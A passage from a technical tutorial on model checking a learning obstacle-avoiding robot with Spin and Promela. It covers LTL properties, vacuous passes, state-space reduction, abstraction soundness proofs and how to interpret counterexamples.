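Kirwan's thesis notes that model checking faces a particular difficulty here, because people have thought the modelling of learning to be outside its scope. As far as the formulas are concerned, though, a learned weight is one more variable, and Spin can check things about it that nobody watching the robot could see:

```promela
ltl bounded { always (wL <= 10 && wR <= 10) }
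ltl keeps   { always (trained implies always trained) }
ltl steady  { eventually always (!changed) }
ltl trains  { eventually trained }
```

`bounded` and `keeps` are safety properties. `bounded` extends the first section's formula to both weights, and `keeps` means that the robot never loses its training. The other two are liveness properties. The flag `changed` is true during any step that raises a weight, so `steady` means that the weights settle.

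For the example robot, `steady` always passes, because each weight can rise only ten times. It passes even if the robot never touches anything, or keeps colliding after both weights reach 10. Only a hit can change a weight, so `settles` implies `steady`, but `steady` does not imply `settles`. For a robot whose weights can also decrease, `steady` would be worth checking because it might well fail.

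`trains` means that training always finishes. As written, the property is far too strong, because it holds only if every possible run has enough collisions on both sides.

### Assumptions about the surroundings

Suppose the model lets the surroundings decide where boxes appear. To refute `trains`, Spin needs only one endless run in which the right antenna never touches anything. The controller has done nothing wrong in that run. The modeller can exclude it by making the formula conditional:

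```promela
ltl trains_touch {
  ((always eventually touchL) && (always eventually touchR))
    implies eventually trained }
```

This covers only runs in which both antennas go on touching things for ever. It still isn't enough for the fragment in the first section, where any touch may slide past without a hit. A robot there could brush boxes on both sides for ever and learn nothing. A stronger assumption uses a flag `lessonL`, which `learn()` sets in any step where a hit follows a recent left touch, and a matching `lessonR`:

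```promela
ltl trains_lesson {
  ((always eventually (lessonL || wL >= 5)) &&
   (always eventually (lessonR || wR >= 5)))
    implies eventually trained }
```

Here the robot keeps getting lessons on each side until the antenna on that side has learned. Without `wL >= 5` and `wR >= 5`, the check would cover only runs in which the robot collides for ever, even though the training is meant to teach it to avoid collisions.

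Assumptions of this kind make a pass less informative. Five lessons on each side bring both weights to 5 by simple addition, so a pass for `trains_lesson` shows little more than that `learn()` counts correctly. When the model includes the grid and the boxes, `trains_touch` is worth trying again, because the geometry then determines which touches lead to hits. A pass would be evidence about that floor as well as the arithmetic.

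The `settles` property needs a different assumption if the antennas can miss touches. Requiring them to work infinitely often isn't enough, because an antenna can work infinitely often and also fail infinitely often, with a collision at each failure. We have to assume that the faults eventually stop, which gives `(eventually always (!missed)) implies eventually always (!hit)`. This assumption may be reasonable for a passing radio disturbance, but hardly for a loose antenna.

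Foraging robots raise the same difficulty. In *Deductive verification of simple foraging robotic behaviours*, Behdenna, Dixon and Fisher wanted to prove properties such as that a robot deposits food infinitely often. They used automatic theorem provers for temporal logic rather than Spin, and had to add formulas to exclude runs in which, for example, a robot stays in its nest forever.

With its built-in fairness option, `-f`, Spin considers only endless runs in which every process keeps taking steps unless it is permanently blocked. If a trolley has its own process, this rules out a run in which the trolley moves forever while the robot stands still. The option does not require a process to try every choice in an `if` or `do` block, so a process that always chooses a box on the left still counts as fair. Holzmann says the option adds search time in proportion to the number of active processes.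 When the robot and the trolley already take turns, it is probably not worth the extra time.

### Passes that mean nothing

`clean` only rules out hits after training, so it passes, and Spin reports no error, if the robot never becomes trained. This could happen because the boxes all stand on the left, the model rounds every weight increase down to zero, or someone forgot to call `learn()`.

This is a vacuous pass, and it seems to be common. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) cites an estimate by Beer and colleagues that typically 20 percent of specifications pass vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. In their experience, such a pass always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the environment. The rate may differ for robot models, but they can go wrong in at least as many ways. *Bounded Loops* (2026) describes vacuity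 checking as a standard step in commercial model checkers.

With Spin, the modeller can test for it by adding a formula that ought to fail:

```promela
ltl untrainable { always (!trained) }
ltl idle        { always (trained implies
                          always (!touchL && !touchR)) }
```

*Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) also adds a formula stating that the precondition never happens. If Spin proves `untrainable`, `clean` passed only because the robot never finishes training. If Spin refutes `untrainable` but proves `idle`, `clean` is true but of no interest. The robot can finish training but never touches anything afterwards, perhaps because it has shut itself into an empty corner.

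The assumptions in a liveness formula need a similar test. The modeller negates everything to the left of `implies` in `trains_lesson` and gives it to Spin as a property. If that property passes, no run satisfies the assumptions, and `trains_lesson` would pass whatever the robot did. A more general method tests whether each part of a formula affects the result. According to *LASA* (2025), the computation this takes grows as that of an ordinary check multiplied by the length of the formula, which is manageable for formulas this short.

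Two of Spin's checks need no extra formula. After a verification completes without errors, Spin lists the statements that no run reached. If the line that turns the robot at `wL >= 5` is on the list, the left antenna never learned. Debian's *Pan.html* also describes a compile-time option, `VAR_RANGES`, that computes the range of values each variable took, up to 255. Neither check can replace `untrainable`. If the left weight reaches 5 in some runs and the right weight reaches 5 in others, but never both in the same run, then every statement is reachable and both ranges reach 5, yet `trained` is never true.

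A frozen model can also produce an empty pass. The previous section's contact test has two overlapping options, one for below 35 mm and one for above 5 mm. If the modeller swapped the two limits, neither option would apply at 20 mm and the robot's process would stop there. Spin treats the last state of a finished run as repeating forever, so if `hit` is false in that state, the frozen robot satisfies `settles`. It therefore makes sense to run Spin's ordinary deadlock check before checking any of the formulas.

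### Showing that the robot can learn

"The robot can learn" means that at least one run leads to training. An LTL property applies to all runs, so it can't express this claim directly. The modeller instead states the claim's exact negation, `untrainable`, and wants Spin to refute it. The counterexample would be a run that starts with both weights at 0 and ends with both at 5 or more.

If the modeller writes the formula as `assert(!trained)` instead, Spin can search breadth-first and return the shortest run in which `trained` becomes true. In principle, five hits are enough if both antennas touch something just before each one. If the shortest run is much longer than that, it is worth investigating, because the boxes may rarely touch both antennas or the code may not register some of the lessons.

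One successful run doesn't show that the robot usually or always learns. The `trains` property checks whether it always does. The successful run may also depend on a contact that the model allows within its rounding margin but a real antenna would miss, so somebody should replay it to check. If a completed search instead proves `untrainable`, no run the model allows will train the robot, however long it drives.

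### What these checks leave out

Spin doesn't calculate probabilities, so a single run with a hit after training violates `clean`, however unlikely that run is. Spin's *probabilities* (1997) manual page defends this by saying that ordinary testing easily catches the likely errors. Repeating an option in an `if` block makes Spin choose it more often in random simulation, but doesn't affect what a verification proves. Spin's LTL can't express the claim that a trained robot has fewer than one hit in a thousand encounters. That requires a probabilistic tool such as PRISM, which can also bound the probability of reaching a given state by a given time, as PRISM's *Real-time Models* shows.

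Because Promela has no clock, a formula can't set a deadline in seconds either. Spin's *Promela Reference* (1997) estimated that each clock variable could multiply the resources a check needs by ten or more, and noted that a property proved without timing holds under all real-time constraints. That doesn't fully apply to the example robot, because its model assumes it reads its sensors every 10 cm. If the physical robot falls behind and travels 15 cm between readings, the proof no longer covers it. The step counter in `prompt` has the same limitation. Three steps take 1.5 seconds at 20 cm per second, but Spin has proved only the number of steps, and someone has to measure the time. DTSpin's *Discrete-time Promela and Spin* describes an extension for systems that depend on timing.

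A pass is also no verdict on how good the behaviour is. A robot that finishes training and then parks for ever satisfies `clean` and `settles`. The modeller can demand more, for example that the robot keeps visiting both halves of the floor:

```promela
ltl patrols { (always eventually (x < 50)) &&
              (always eventually (x >= 50)) }
```

Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues note in *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions* that experts commonly use LTL to state robot missions. But if two controllers both pass `patrols`, Spin does not rank one that crosses the floor in ten seconds above one that takes an hour. The modeller could add counters and set a limit on hits or steps, but someone has to choose the limit, and the counters enlarge the search.

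| Property | Type | Assumptions or checks needed | What a pass means in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| `bounded`: weights stay at or below 10 | Safety | None about future events | No run takes a weight above 10 |
| `clean`: no hits after training | Safety | Refute `untrainable` and `idle` | A trained robot never has another hit |
| `prompt`: turns away within three steps | Safety | Refute `always (!hit)`; measure the step time if seconds matter | The way ahead is clear within three steps of any hit |
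| `settles`: hits eventually stop | Liveness | Sensor faults stop; the model doesn't freeze | Every run has only finitely many hits, perhaps very many |
| `steady`: weights settle | Liveness | None for this robot | The weights stop changing, whether or not they are useful |
| `trains_lesson`: training finishes | Liveness | Lessons continue on each side until that antenna has learned | Enough lessons always produce a trained robot |
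| `untrainable`: training never happens | Safety | None; the modeller hopes it fails | The robot cannot learn; a failure shows that it can |

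## Keeping the search feasible without losing the proof

A pass for any of these properties is a proof only if Spin visited every reachable state, and the usual obstacle is the memory needed to store them all.

With one fixed arrangement of posts, the example robot has 10,000 positions, 36 headings and 11 × 11 = 121 pairs of weights, so at most 43,560,000 states. The true total will be lower because some combinations never occur, such as a robot standing inside a post. At 100 bytes per state, the maximum would take up about 4.4 GB. The 100-byte figure is realistic. *Applications and Limitations of the SPIN model checker* (Radziwiłowicz, 2026) reports a Spin run on a small binary-search program with 54.3 million states, which used about 102 bytes per state and took 22 seconds in total on a laptop.

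Small additions to the model can make the search need too much memory. Suppose the learning rule has to know whether each antenna touched something in each of the last four steps. Those eight yes-or-no values multiply the number of states by 256, to about 11.2 billion, which would take 1.1 TB to store. Spin could search that many states in about 75 minutes at the laptop's speed, so memory is the tighter limit. A flag such as `trained` adds no states, because the weights already determine its value.

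Disk storage is cheaper than memory but much slower. *An analysis of bitstate hashing* (Holzmann, 1996) points out that a search generates states in no useful order, so each new one needs its own disk read. At a hundredth of a second per read, 10 million states take more than a day. A modern solid-state drive is perhaps a hundred times faster, but 11.2 billion states would still take about two weeks.

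All these figures are for a single layout. There are about 8.3 × 10¹⁷ ways to place five posts in 10,000 cells, and checking them one by one at 20 seconds each would take more than 500 billion years. Because the floor is square, layouts that are rotations or reflections of each other need checking only once, but this reduces the work by a factor of eight at most.

### How learning multiplies states

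Without learning, the robot would have only 360,000 states per layout. The two weights multiply that by 121, and two more antennas with their own weights would multiply it by 121 again, to 5.3 billion.

Learning also means that Spin reaches already stored states less often. If a robot with a fixed controller drives round a post and returns to the same cell and heading, Spin has already stored that state and backtracks. But the example robot may have hit something on the way round, and one of its weights may have risen as a result. Spin then treats this as a new state and has to search everything that follows again.

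The upper limit of 10 on each weight keeps the number of states manageable. Without it, every lesson would lead to a new state until the variable reached its maximum. A Promela `byte` holds values from 0 to 255, so two unlimited weights would allow 23.6 billion states. Worse, the next lesson after 255 would reset the weight to 0, erasing everything the modelled robot had learned for that antenna.

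Floating-point weights in embedded C make the search even harder. A single-precision number can take about 1.1 billion different values between 0 and 10, so two weights have about 10¹⁸ combinations. The robot would reach only a tiny fraction of them, but rounding makes that fraction larger. In double precision, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 differs slightly from 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1, so the same three weight updates in a different order lead to a different state. If a weight lost 1 percent of its value at every step, a robot circling an empty floor would reach a new state at each step for thousands of steps.

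### Savings that keep the proof

Spin reduces the search mainly through partial-order reduction. Suppose a robot, a trolley and a lift each have their own process, and each takes one step that affects only its own variables. The three steps can happen in six different orders, which together pass through eight states but all end in the same one. If the property doesn't depend on the intermediate states, Spin can follow a single order through four states. Spin works out which statements allow this before the search begins. Holzmann cites an independent proof, made with the theorem prover HOL, that the method preserves both safety and liveness properties. Using the "next" operator in a property can invalidate the reduction.

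Holzmann gives typical savings of 10 to 90 percent. For a lock shared by six processes, Radziwiłowicz found that the reduction cut 51.9 million states to 18.8 million and the time from 42 seconds to 8. The reduction made no difference to the binary-search program, which has only one process and therefore no orders to choose between. The example robot is also a single process, so it will gain little or nothing. Modelling the trolley as a separate process won't help much either if the robot and the trolley keep checking each other's position.

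Grouping statements helps with a single process too. When Radziwiłowicz put parts of the lock model into `d_step` blocks, which Spin treats as single steps, the number of states fell from 51.9 million to 6.0 million. Grouping changes a model with several processes, because the others can no longer interrupt the block. A model with one process avoids that problem, but `d_step` can still remove runs from it. If a block contains an open choice, Spin always takes the first available option, as Holzmann's manual explains. If a modeller put the choice between a felt and a missed touch inside a `d_step` block, the model would lose all the runs that depend on the second option, whereas an `atomic` block would keep both options.

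Spin can also store the same states more compactly. The `COLLAPSE` option keeps one copy of each set of values that a process or the shared variables have taken, and describes each state as a short list of references to those copies. This loses no information, so a completed search is still a proof. According to Debian's manual page, the option can shrink states by up to 80 to 90 percent, but the reduction in Radziwiłowicz's binary-search test was only 14 percent, and the search took almost twice as long.

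### Storage that can lose states

When the full states don't fit in memory, Spin offers two methods that store less. Hash-compact stores a short code computed from each state, 48 bits long by default. Bitstate hashing keeps one long row of bits, all 0 at the start, and computes a few positions in the row from each state. If the bits at those positions are all 1, Spin assumes it has already visited the state. Otherwise it sets them to 1 and continues the search from that state.

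Two different states can end up with the same code or the same positions. Spin then skips a state it has never visited, and perhaps many of that state's descendants. If one of them contained an error, the pass is false, as Melatti, Palmer and Gopalakrishnan (2007), in *Precision On Demand*, explain. Radziwiłowicz's results for the binary-search program show how much this can vary:

| Storage | States visited | Memory (MiB) | Time (s) |
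|---|---|---|---|
| Default (exact) | 54,334,024 | 5,278 | 21.9 |
| `COLLAPSE` (exact) | 54,334,024 | 4,564 | 40.4 |
| Hash-compact (can lose states) | 27,566,498 | 1,061 | 8.5 |
| Bitstate (can lose states) | 54,328,450 | 1,116 | 9.6 |

Hash-compact missed almost half the states. Radziwiłowicz attributes this to collisions between codes, but an ideal 48-bit code should produce only about five collisions among 54 million states. Perhaps the code worked poorly for this program, or a few early collisions cut off large parts of the search. Someone who ran only the hash-compact search would have had no exact state count to compare with its result.

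Bitstate hashing covers more states than hash compaction when memory is very short. In Holzmann's tests on a protocol with 427,567 states, exact storage took 72 MB. With about a quarter of a megabyte, or five bits per state, bitstate hashing reached 86 percent of the states and hash compaction reached 8 percent. Similar bitstate coverage of the robot's 11.2 billion states would need about 7 GB instead of 1.1 TB, but would leave some 1.6 billion unvisited. With more memory, hash compaction does better, and Dillinger and Manolios say it has a good probability of full coverage at around 36 bits per state. However, Holzmann notes that no method can guarantee full coverage when memory is too small to hold all the states exactly.

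In a bitstate search, a failure is more reliable than a pass. Spin still computes each step from the full state and approximates only its record of visited states, so any counterexample it finds is an actual run of the model. This makes the method useful for finding errors early, and Spin's roadmap suggests using it as a fast first scan as well as a last resort.

### Telling whether the search finished

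A search can also miss states even when plenty of memory is left. By default, the verifier follows a path for at most 10,000 steps and then backtracks. A model with tens of millions of states can easily have longer paths.

A search cut off by its depth limit can look like a pass. *Re: ARC model specified in spinroot/promela* (Leidinger, 2023), a post to a FreeBSD mailing list, includes a run in which Spin reported `errors: 0` after 0.164 seconds. The output also listed one stored state, a reached depth of 9999 and the message "max search depth too small", so the search had proved nothing about the model as a whole.

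The search hadn't even proved that there were no errors within 10,000 steps. For example, it might first reach a cell beside a stairwell by a winding path of 9,999 steps, store the state and turn back. If it later reaches the same state in 12 steps, it finds the state already stored and turns back again, so it never checks step 13, where the robot falls. The compile-time option `REACH` fixes this by making Spin record each state's depth and search again from any state it reaches by a shorter path. Spin can then rule out errors up to the limit, though not beyond it.

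It is usually better to raise the limit with `-m` until no path reaches it. In Leidinger's run, the stack for 10,000 steps took 0.534 MB. At that rate, 50 million steps would need about 2.7 GB. The option `-b` is a useful safeguard because it makes exceeding the limit an error.

Before treating `errors: 0` as a proof, the user should check a few other lines of the output:

- The heading should be "Full statespace search for". Spin prints a different one for bitstate or hash-compact storage.
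- There should be no warning about memory or search depth, and the depth reached should be below the limit.
- The `never claim` line should have a plus sign and name the right formula. For a liveness property, `acceptance cycles` needs a plus sign too.
- The number of states stored should be plausible for the model.

The line about hash conflicts is harmless in a full search. It means that some states fell into the same slot of the table and Spin compared them in full to tell them apart. The list of unreached statements doesn't show that a search finished, because Leidinger's truncated run printed one as well. In a truncated search, a statement may be listed as unreached only because Spin stopped before getting to it.

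### The floor as the robot meets it

None of this helps with 8.3 × 10¹⁷ layouts, so the modeller has to leave out details that don't affect the robot's behaviour.

The weights are a simple example. Once a weight reaches the threshold of 5, it never falls back, so the values from 5 to 10 all lead to the same behaviour. Merging them leaves six values per weight, which reduces the number of pairs from 121 to 36. The merge is safe for `clean` and `settles`, which depend only on hits and on whether the weights have reached 5. It doesn't work for `steady`, because the merged model can't represent a rise from 5 to 6.

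Simplifying position saves many more states. The antenna signals depend only on where a post is relative to the robot. A robot-centred abstraction therefore drops the robot's position and heading and the layout of the posts. It records only whether a post is within 20 cm and, if so, the nearest post's distance in ten 2 cm bands and its bearing from the robot's nose in 36 ten-degree steps. That gives 10 × 36 + 1 = 361 situations, or 361 × 121 = 43,681 states with the full set of weights, which need about 4.4 MB. Adding the eight touch memories raises the total to 11.2 million states, instead of 11.2 billion.

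The model assumes that at most one post is ever in range, which is true if the posts' centres are more than 40 cm apart. To keep the argument short, it also treats the floor as wrapping round, so a robot that drives off the right edge comes back on the left and never meets a wall. A real wall would need its own description, and in a corner two walls would be in range.

Since the model no longer knows where the other posts are, it has to let a new one appear whenever one might. This fragment, which uses the `any` loop from the section on writing the model, runs when nothing is in range after a move:

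```promela
#define NONE 10    /* dist 0 to 9: bands of 2 cm; 10: no post in range */

inline newcomer()
{
  if
  :: dist = NONE; bear = 0            /* nothing comes into range */
  :: any(dist, 5); dist = dist + 4;   /* a post 8 to 20 cm away,  */
     any(bear, 35)                    /* in any direction         */
  fi
}
```

Setting `bear` to 0 when there is no post keeps that situation as one state instead of 36. The distances have to span at least the length of a step, because a post just outside the robot's range can be almost a full step inside it after one move. A post just over 20 cm away can be just over 10 cm away after the robot drives 10 cm towards it. Rounding to grid cells can lengthen a modelled step to 11.7 cm, which brings the post as close as 8.3 cm.

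As the robot drives, a post already in range moves relative to it, and the bands are too coarse to determine the post's new position exactly. If the post starts 14 to 16 cm away and within 5 degrees of straight ahead, a 10 cm drive can leave it in either of two distance bands and at several bearings, giving eight possible combinations before any allowance for rounding to cells. The abstract model must include all the possible positions. Where the bands don't determine whether an antenna touched the post, the model must include both outcomes.

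### Proving that nothing is missing

To show that the abstraction is sound, we need a simulation relation, which is a way of matching detailed states to abstract ones. Here, a detailed state matches an abstract state if the weights, flags and touch memories are the same in both, and the abstract state gives the right band and bearing for the post in range, or correctly says that there is none. The proof has to establish three things:

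1. Every starting state of the detailed model matches a starting state of the abstract model.
2. Matching states agree on everything the property mentions.
3. Whenever the detailed model can take a step from a state, the abstract model can take a step from any matching state, and the two new states also match.

The detailed robot can start in any cell and at any heading, with both weights at 0. The abstract model must therefore allow a start in any of the 361 situations, also with both weights at 0.

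The definition guarantees agreement on labels, the facts that a property refers to, when they depend only on the weights and flags, as `hit` and `trained` do. Agreement fails for `patrols`, which requires the robot to keep visiting both halves of the floor. That property can't be expressed in the abstract model because the model has no `x`.

If no post is in range before or after the robot moves, the abstract model can choose `NONE`. If a post comes into range, it must be between 8.3 and 20 cm away, and `newcomer()` allows every band and bearing the post could have. If a post drops out of range, another may come into range in the same step, so the abstract model runs `newcomer()` in that case too.

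The remaining case is a post that stays in range throughout. On a floor that wraps round, the outcome of a move depends only on the heading and on how many cells the post is from the robot in each direction. If posts stand at the centres of cells, there are only about 11,000 combinations within 20 cm. A short program can apply the detailed model's rules to each combination and record the resulting band, bearing and set of touches. If the abstract model includes every recorded result, this case is complete.

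After the move, both models have the same touches, hits and weights, so running the same `learn()` gives them the same new weights. Both also turn the robot by the same multiple of ten degrees, which shifts the post's bearing by the same amount. The new states therefore match, and the same argument applies to every later step.

If the detailed model had a run that broke `clean`, we could follow it step by step and build an abstract run with the same hits and training, which would break `clean` too. So if Spin has searched the whole abstract model and found no such run, the detailed model doesn't have one either. The argument also works for endless runs, so a pass for `settles` carries over too. It depends on the layout only through the 40 cm spacing, so one search of 43,681 states covers every layout that meets this requirement, including more than a fifth of the 8.3 × 10¹⁷ layouts with five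 posts. Kirwan proved an abstraction of this kind sound for the Glasgow robot, which a later section covers.

Holzmann and Joshi require more of their abstractions for embedded C code, because Spin then skips any state that looks the same under the abstraction as one it has already explored. States that look the same must therefore be able to match each other's steps, a condition called bisimulation. Merging the weights from 5 to 10 meets this condition for `clean` and `settles`, but merging positions into bands does not, because two robots that start in the same band can end up in different bands.

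Their largest example is the program that decides which of a Mars rover's activities may use its motors, antennas and other shared resources. With three users competing for three resources, the original code had 11.5 million states and took 24 minutes to check. Hiding irrelevant details, such as the pointers that link list items, reduced this to 261,543 states and 5 seconds. However, they work through the soundness proof only for noughts and crosses. The full problem of 11 users and 15 resources also remained too large for an exhaustive search.

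### False alarms and false passes

The simulation relation holds in only one direction, because every detailed run has an abstract counterpart but some abstract runs could not happen on any floor. For example, in the abstract model the robot may be just over 20 cm past one post when it meets the next one 9 cm ahead, although the posts would then be only about 30 cm apart. A failure that depends on such a run is spurious, and the next section explains how to deal with it.

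Liveness properties are especially prone to this. If the robot moved 1 cm at a time, a post straight ahead could stay in the 14 to 16 cm band for ever in the model, because a step that short can always begin and end in the same band. Spin would report that the robot drives towards the post for ever without reaching it.

The formula `untrainable` needs particular care because the modeller hopes Spin will refute it. If Spin proves it for the abstract model, the detailed robot can't learn either. But if Spin refutes it, the run that trains the robot may be impossible in the detailed model, so the modeller has to find a similar run there before concluding that the robot can learn.

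A missing behaviour is more dangerous than an extra one, because it can produce a false pass. Suppose the antennas reach 10 cm ahead. The modeller might let new posts appear only in the outermost band, at 18 to 20 cm, because posts come in from outside. In the model, a post straight ahead then appears at, say, 19 cm and is 9 cm away after the next step. An antenna touches it and a trained robot turns away, so Spin reports no error for head-on approaches.

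In the detailed model, the post can be at 21 cm, then at 11 cm, where the antennas still can't reach it, and then at 1 cm, which counts as a hit. The step from 21 cm to 11 cm has no counterpart in the abstract model, so the third condition fails, and the abstract model's pass doesn't guarantee that the detailed model passes. These antennas really are too short for a robot that reads its sensors only every 10 cm, a fault the abstract model misses.

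The spacing of the posts matters for the same reason. If two posts stand 15 cm apart, a robot that turns away from one may drive straight into the other, and the abstract model doesn't include that run. Someone has to measure the distances between posts or enlarge the model to record two posts instead of one. The larger model has at most 361 × 361 × 121 states, or about 15.8 million, which is still little more than a third of the number needed to model a single layout in full detail.

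## Reading a counterexample and deciding what to change

When a check fails, Spin returns a run that breaks the property. That run may be impossible on a real floor, so the modeller first has to work out what happens in it and whether the robot could do the same.

### Traces, loops and replay

A counterexample to `clean` ends at the violation, and one to `settles` ends in a loop. The replay prints `START OF CYCLE` where the loop begins, as in the sample output in *some handling of cycles in spin traces*, a code change to the Syndicate programming language's tools. If nothing moves in the loop, the model has probably frozen.

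Two commands cover most of the work on a safety failure:

```
spin -search -bfs robot.pml      # find the shortest trace
spin -p -g -replay robot.pml     # print each step and the global variables
```

The model file must not change between the search and the replay, so any extra print statements have to go in before the search. If the model contains embedded C, the compiled verifier does the replay.

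A depth-first search reports the first error it finds, which may be at the end of a very long path. In one planning problem in the benchmark table *planning dfs*, the search found an error at a depth of 177,479 steps, although that error was only 23 steps from the start. Breadth-first search avoids this problem but works only for safety properties. It suits `clean` because the example robot never loses its training, so the modeller can replace the formula with `assert(!(trained && hit))` at the end of each step. For other searches, Debian's list of verifier options includes `-i`, which looks for the shortest path to an error but needs more computation, and `-I`, which is faster but approximate.

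### A post between the antennas

To explain the next two failures, suppose the long antennas are 15 cm long and point straight ahead, 6 cm apart, with the inner sensor midway between them. A touch on a trained antenna turns the robot 90 degrees away, and a hit turns it 180 degrees. The posts are 4 cm thick, so a post centred on the robot's path passes between the antennas with 1 cm to spare on each side.

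In the robot-centred model from the previous section, the shortest trace that breaks `clean` has six hits. In the first five encounters, both antennas touch the post just before the hit, so each hit raises both weights by 1. The trace then ends like this:

| Moment | Nearest post | Long antennas | Inner sensor | Weights afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth hit | At the nose | Both touched just before | Hit | 5, 5 |
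| 1 step later | 10–12 cm behind | No touch | No hit | 5, 5 (`trained` is true) |
| 2 steps later | A new one, 10–12 cm ahead | No touch | No hit | 5, 5 |
| 3 steps later | At the nose | No touch | Hit | 5, 5 |

*Towards Efficient Verification of Parallel Applications with Mc SimGrid* (2025) recommends looking for the critical transition, the step that makes the failure inevitable. Here it is the third row, where both antennas miss the new post and nothing triggers a turn afterward.

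The first five encounters are impossible, though, because a 4 cm post can't touch two antennas 6 cm apart at the same time. The model allows them because a post 10 to 12 cm away and within 5 degrees of straight ahead may be up to 1.05 cm to either side. That is slightly more than the 1 cm clearance, so either antenna might touch, and the model makes a separate choice for each, which lets both touch at once.

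Although the robot could never have followed Spin's trace, the last encounter is possible, so the fault is real. To show this, the modeller has to find a realistic way to train the robot first. For example, two posts could stand 64 cm apart, both 1.5 cm north of the line along which the robot drives. Going east, the robot touches the first post with its left antenna, hits it and turns round. Going west, it touches the second with its right antenna, hits it and turns round again. After ten hits both weights are 5. At the next touch the robot turns south, where a third post stands exactly in its path, and the eleventh hit violates `clean`.

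### Hits that never stop

In the simplest counterexample to `settles`, both weights stay at 0. Every post passes between the antennas, so `learn()` has no recent touch to reward and the robot keeps colliding forever. The trace doesn't show whether a fully trained robot would do better. To find out, the modeller can start the model with both weights at 10.

The check still fails. In the abstract loop, the robot hits a post, turns round and drives until the post is out of range. A new post then appears straight ahead, passes between the antennas and hits the inner sensor. The loop takes three steps, and the weights stay at 10. The weights can't prevent this collision because each one only sets the robot's response when an antenna touches something.

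Replaying a loop takes more care than replaying a finite trace. The abstract state repeats after three steps, but the robot's position may not, and a detailed run that follows the loop twice might leave it on the third pass. The modeller therefore needs a layout in which the full detailed state repeats. Two posts 64 cm apart work if both are exactly on the robot's line. Their facing sides are 60 cm apart, so the robot takes six steps to reach one, turns round and takes six steps back. After these 12 steps, its position, heading and weights are the same as at the start.

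A physical robot would probably escape from this loop. If it turns one degree too far, then after 64 cm the next post is about 1.1 cm off its line, and an antenna touches the post. The loop continues forever only if the turning errors stay tiny or cancel out. `clean` can fail after just one unlucky approach, so its failure matters more in practice.

### Finding the fault

The two failures suggest an order of work:

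1. Replay the trace in Spin and find the critical step.
2. Reproduce the run in the detailed model, or in a simulator with exact positions. This means choosing a layout, a starting position and the outcome of each open choice.
3. If the run can't happen there, find the first step that is impossible. The abstraction is too loose at that point. Then look for a similar run that is possible before dismissing the failure.
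4. If the detailed run does happen, compare it with the physical robot. If the robot behaves differently under the same conditions, the model is wrong.
5. If the robot behaves the same way, ask whether it is meant to cope with those surroundings. If not, the environment assumptions are missing a restriction.
6. If it is meant to cope, ask whether the behaviour is actually unacceptable. If it is acceptable, the property is wrong. Otherwise the controller needs to change.

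In *Adaptive Model Checking*, Groce, Peled and Yannakakis automate the comparison with the real system. If the system can execute the counterexample, their method reports an error. If it can't, the method uses the difference to correct the model, then checks it again. They assume that the experimenter can reset the system and see whether it accepts each input, which is easier with software than with a physical robot.

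A simulator can mislead the modeller at the second step. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) shows objects hanging from a fully open gripper in simulated robot benchmarks. In one task, five robotics engineers judged 37 of 40 clips flagged by an automatic detector to be physically implausible. A simulator might also get contact with a thin post wrong, so the 1 cm clearance is worth confirming with a ruler. Never having seen a failure in simulation isn't a reason to dismiss the trace either. In *Model checking for improved adaptive behaviour* (2013), Miller, Kirwan and colleagues used model checking to refute an assumption about the Glasgow robot that had come from simulation.

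Long traces are hard to read, so *ModelWisdom* (2026) uses language models to summarise and explain them for TLA+. Moreira and Campos propose similar explanations for people without training in formal verification, but simpler language models gave inadequate results, according to Newcomb and Ochoa's review. Explaining a trace helps with reading the counterexample but not with deciding what to change, because the model's text doesn't contain the real distance between the antennas.

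### What each repair does to the guarantee

The abstraction goes wrong by choosing separately for each antenna and at each step. A post's sideways distance from the robot's path doesn't change while the robot drives straight, so the model can choose that distance once per approach, from six zones, and derive every touch and hit from it. This raises the maximum number of states from 43,681 to about 262,000. The guarantee still covers the same floors, provided the modeller proves the simulation relation again. The proof has to use exact positions, because rounding to grid cells can change a post's sideways distance when the robot drives at an angle to the grid.

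*Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) uses a cruder repair. It simulates each counterexample in the actual model and, if the run never reaches an unsafe state, removes only that case and searches again. This is reasonable for finding a true failure, but it is a slow way to reach a proof if there are thousands of similar false alarms.

A counterexample may come from a mistake in the model. Suppose someone had typed 16 cm for the gap between the antennas. The trace might then show a box 10 cm wide passing between them, though the real robot would have touched it. Correcting the number is easy, but every earlier successful check used the wrong model and no longer counts. Groce and colleagues point out that finding no counterexample in an inaccurate model supports no conclusion about the system.

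The modeller could keep the controller and change the environment assumptions, requiring every post to be at least 7 cm thick. Any post on a collision course would then touch at least one antenna. A pass would apply only to floors without thinner posts, which excludes many chair legs, so the modeller would have to report the restriction with the result. Baxter and colleagues (2023) observe that roboticists often have such restrictions in mind but rarely record them precisely, or at all.

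A minimum width is a reasonable assumption because someone can measure the posts before switching the robot on. Assuming that no post ever comes straight at the robot would also make `clean` pass, but only by removing the runs in which the controller fails. Nobody can guarantee that assumption in advance, because whether a post comes straight at the robot depends partly on how the robot steers. Assuming that hits eventually stop would be even worse, because that is what `settles` is supposed to check.

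Automatic design of controllers has a related problem. A controller can satisfy its specification by forcing its environment to violate the specification's assumptions, and a check called well-separation tests for this. *Realizability Is Not Enough* (2026) includes that check and describes robot specifications that passed the standard test for whether a suitable controller exists but failed a later audit.

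One option is to add a third antenna midway between the other two, where it would touch any post on course for the inner sensor. In the controller, it would have its own learned weight, `wM`, and the same threshold of 5. This changes the robot itself, so the guarantee can cover 4 cm posts again, but the earlier physical trials used a different machine.

With the third antenna in the model, the property `clean` passes immediately, but only because the robot never counts as trained. Every post that hits the inner sensor now touches the middle antenna first, so each hit raises `wM`. After five hits, the robot turns away in time from every post on its path, and the hits stop. A single post can't touch both outer antennas, so those five hits add at most 5 to `wL` and `wR` combined, while the old definition of `trained` requires 5 on each.

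The right repair is to define `trained` as `wM >= 5`. `clean` then means that the robot has no more hits once its middle antenna has learned, which is what the designer wanted. This redefinition strengthens the claim, but others can weaken it, for example by allowing one hit after training. The reported guarantee then has to include the exception.

### Checking everything again

A modeller who reruns only the failed check can easily miss the empty pass. Rerunning `untrainable` reveals it, because Spin now proves that the robot never becomes trained. A robot that turns away more often may also stop satisfying `patrols`, and `bounded` does not cover the new weight until someone adds it.

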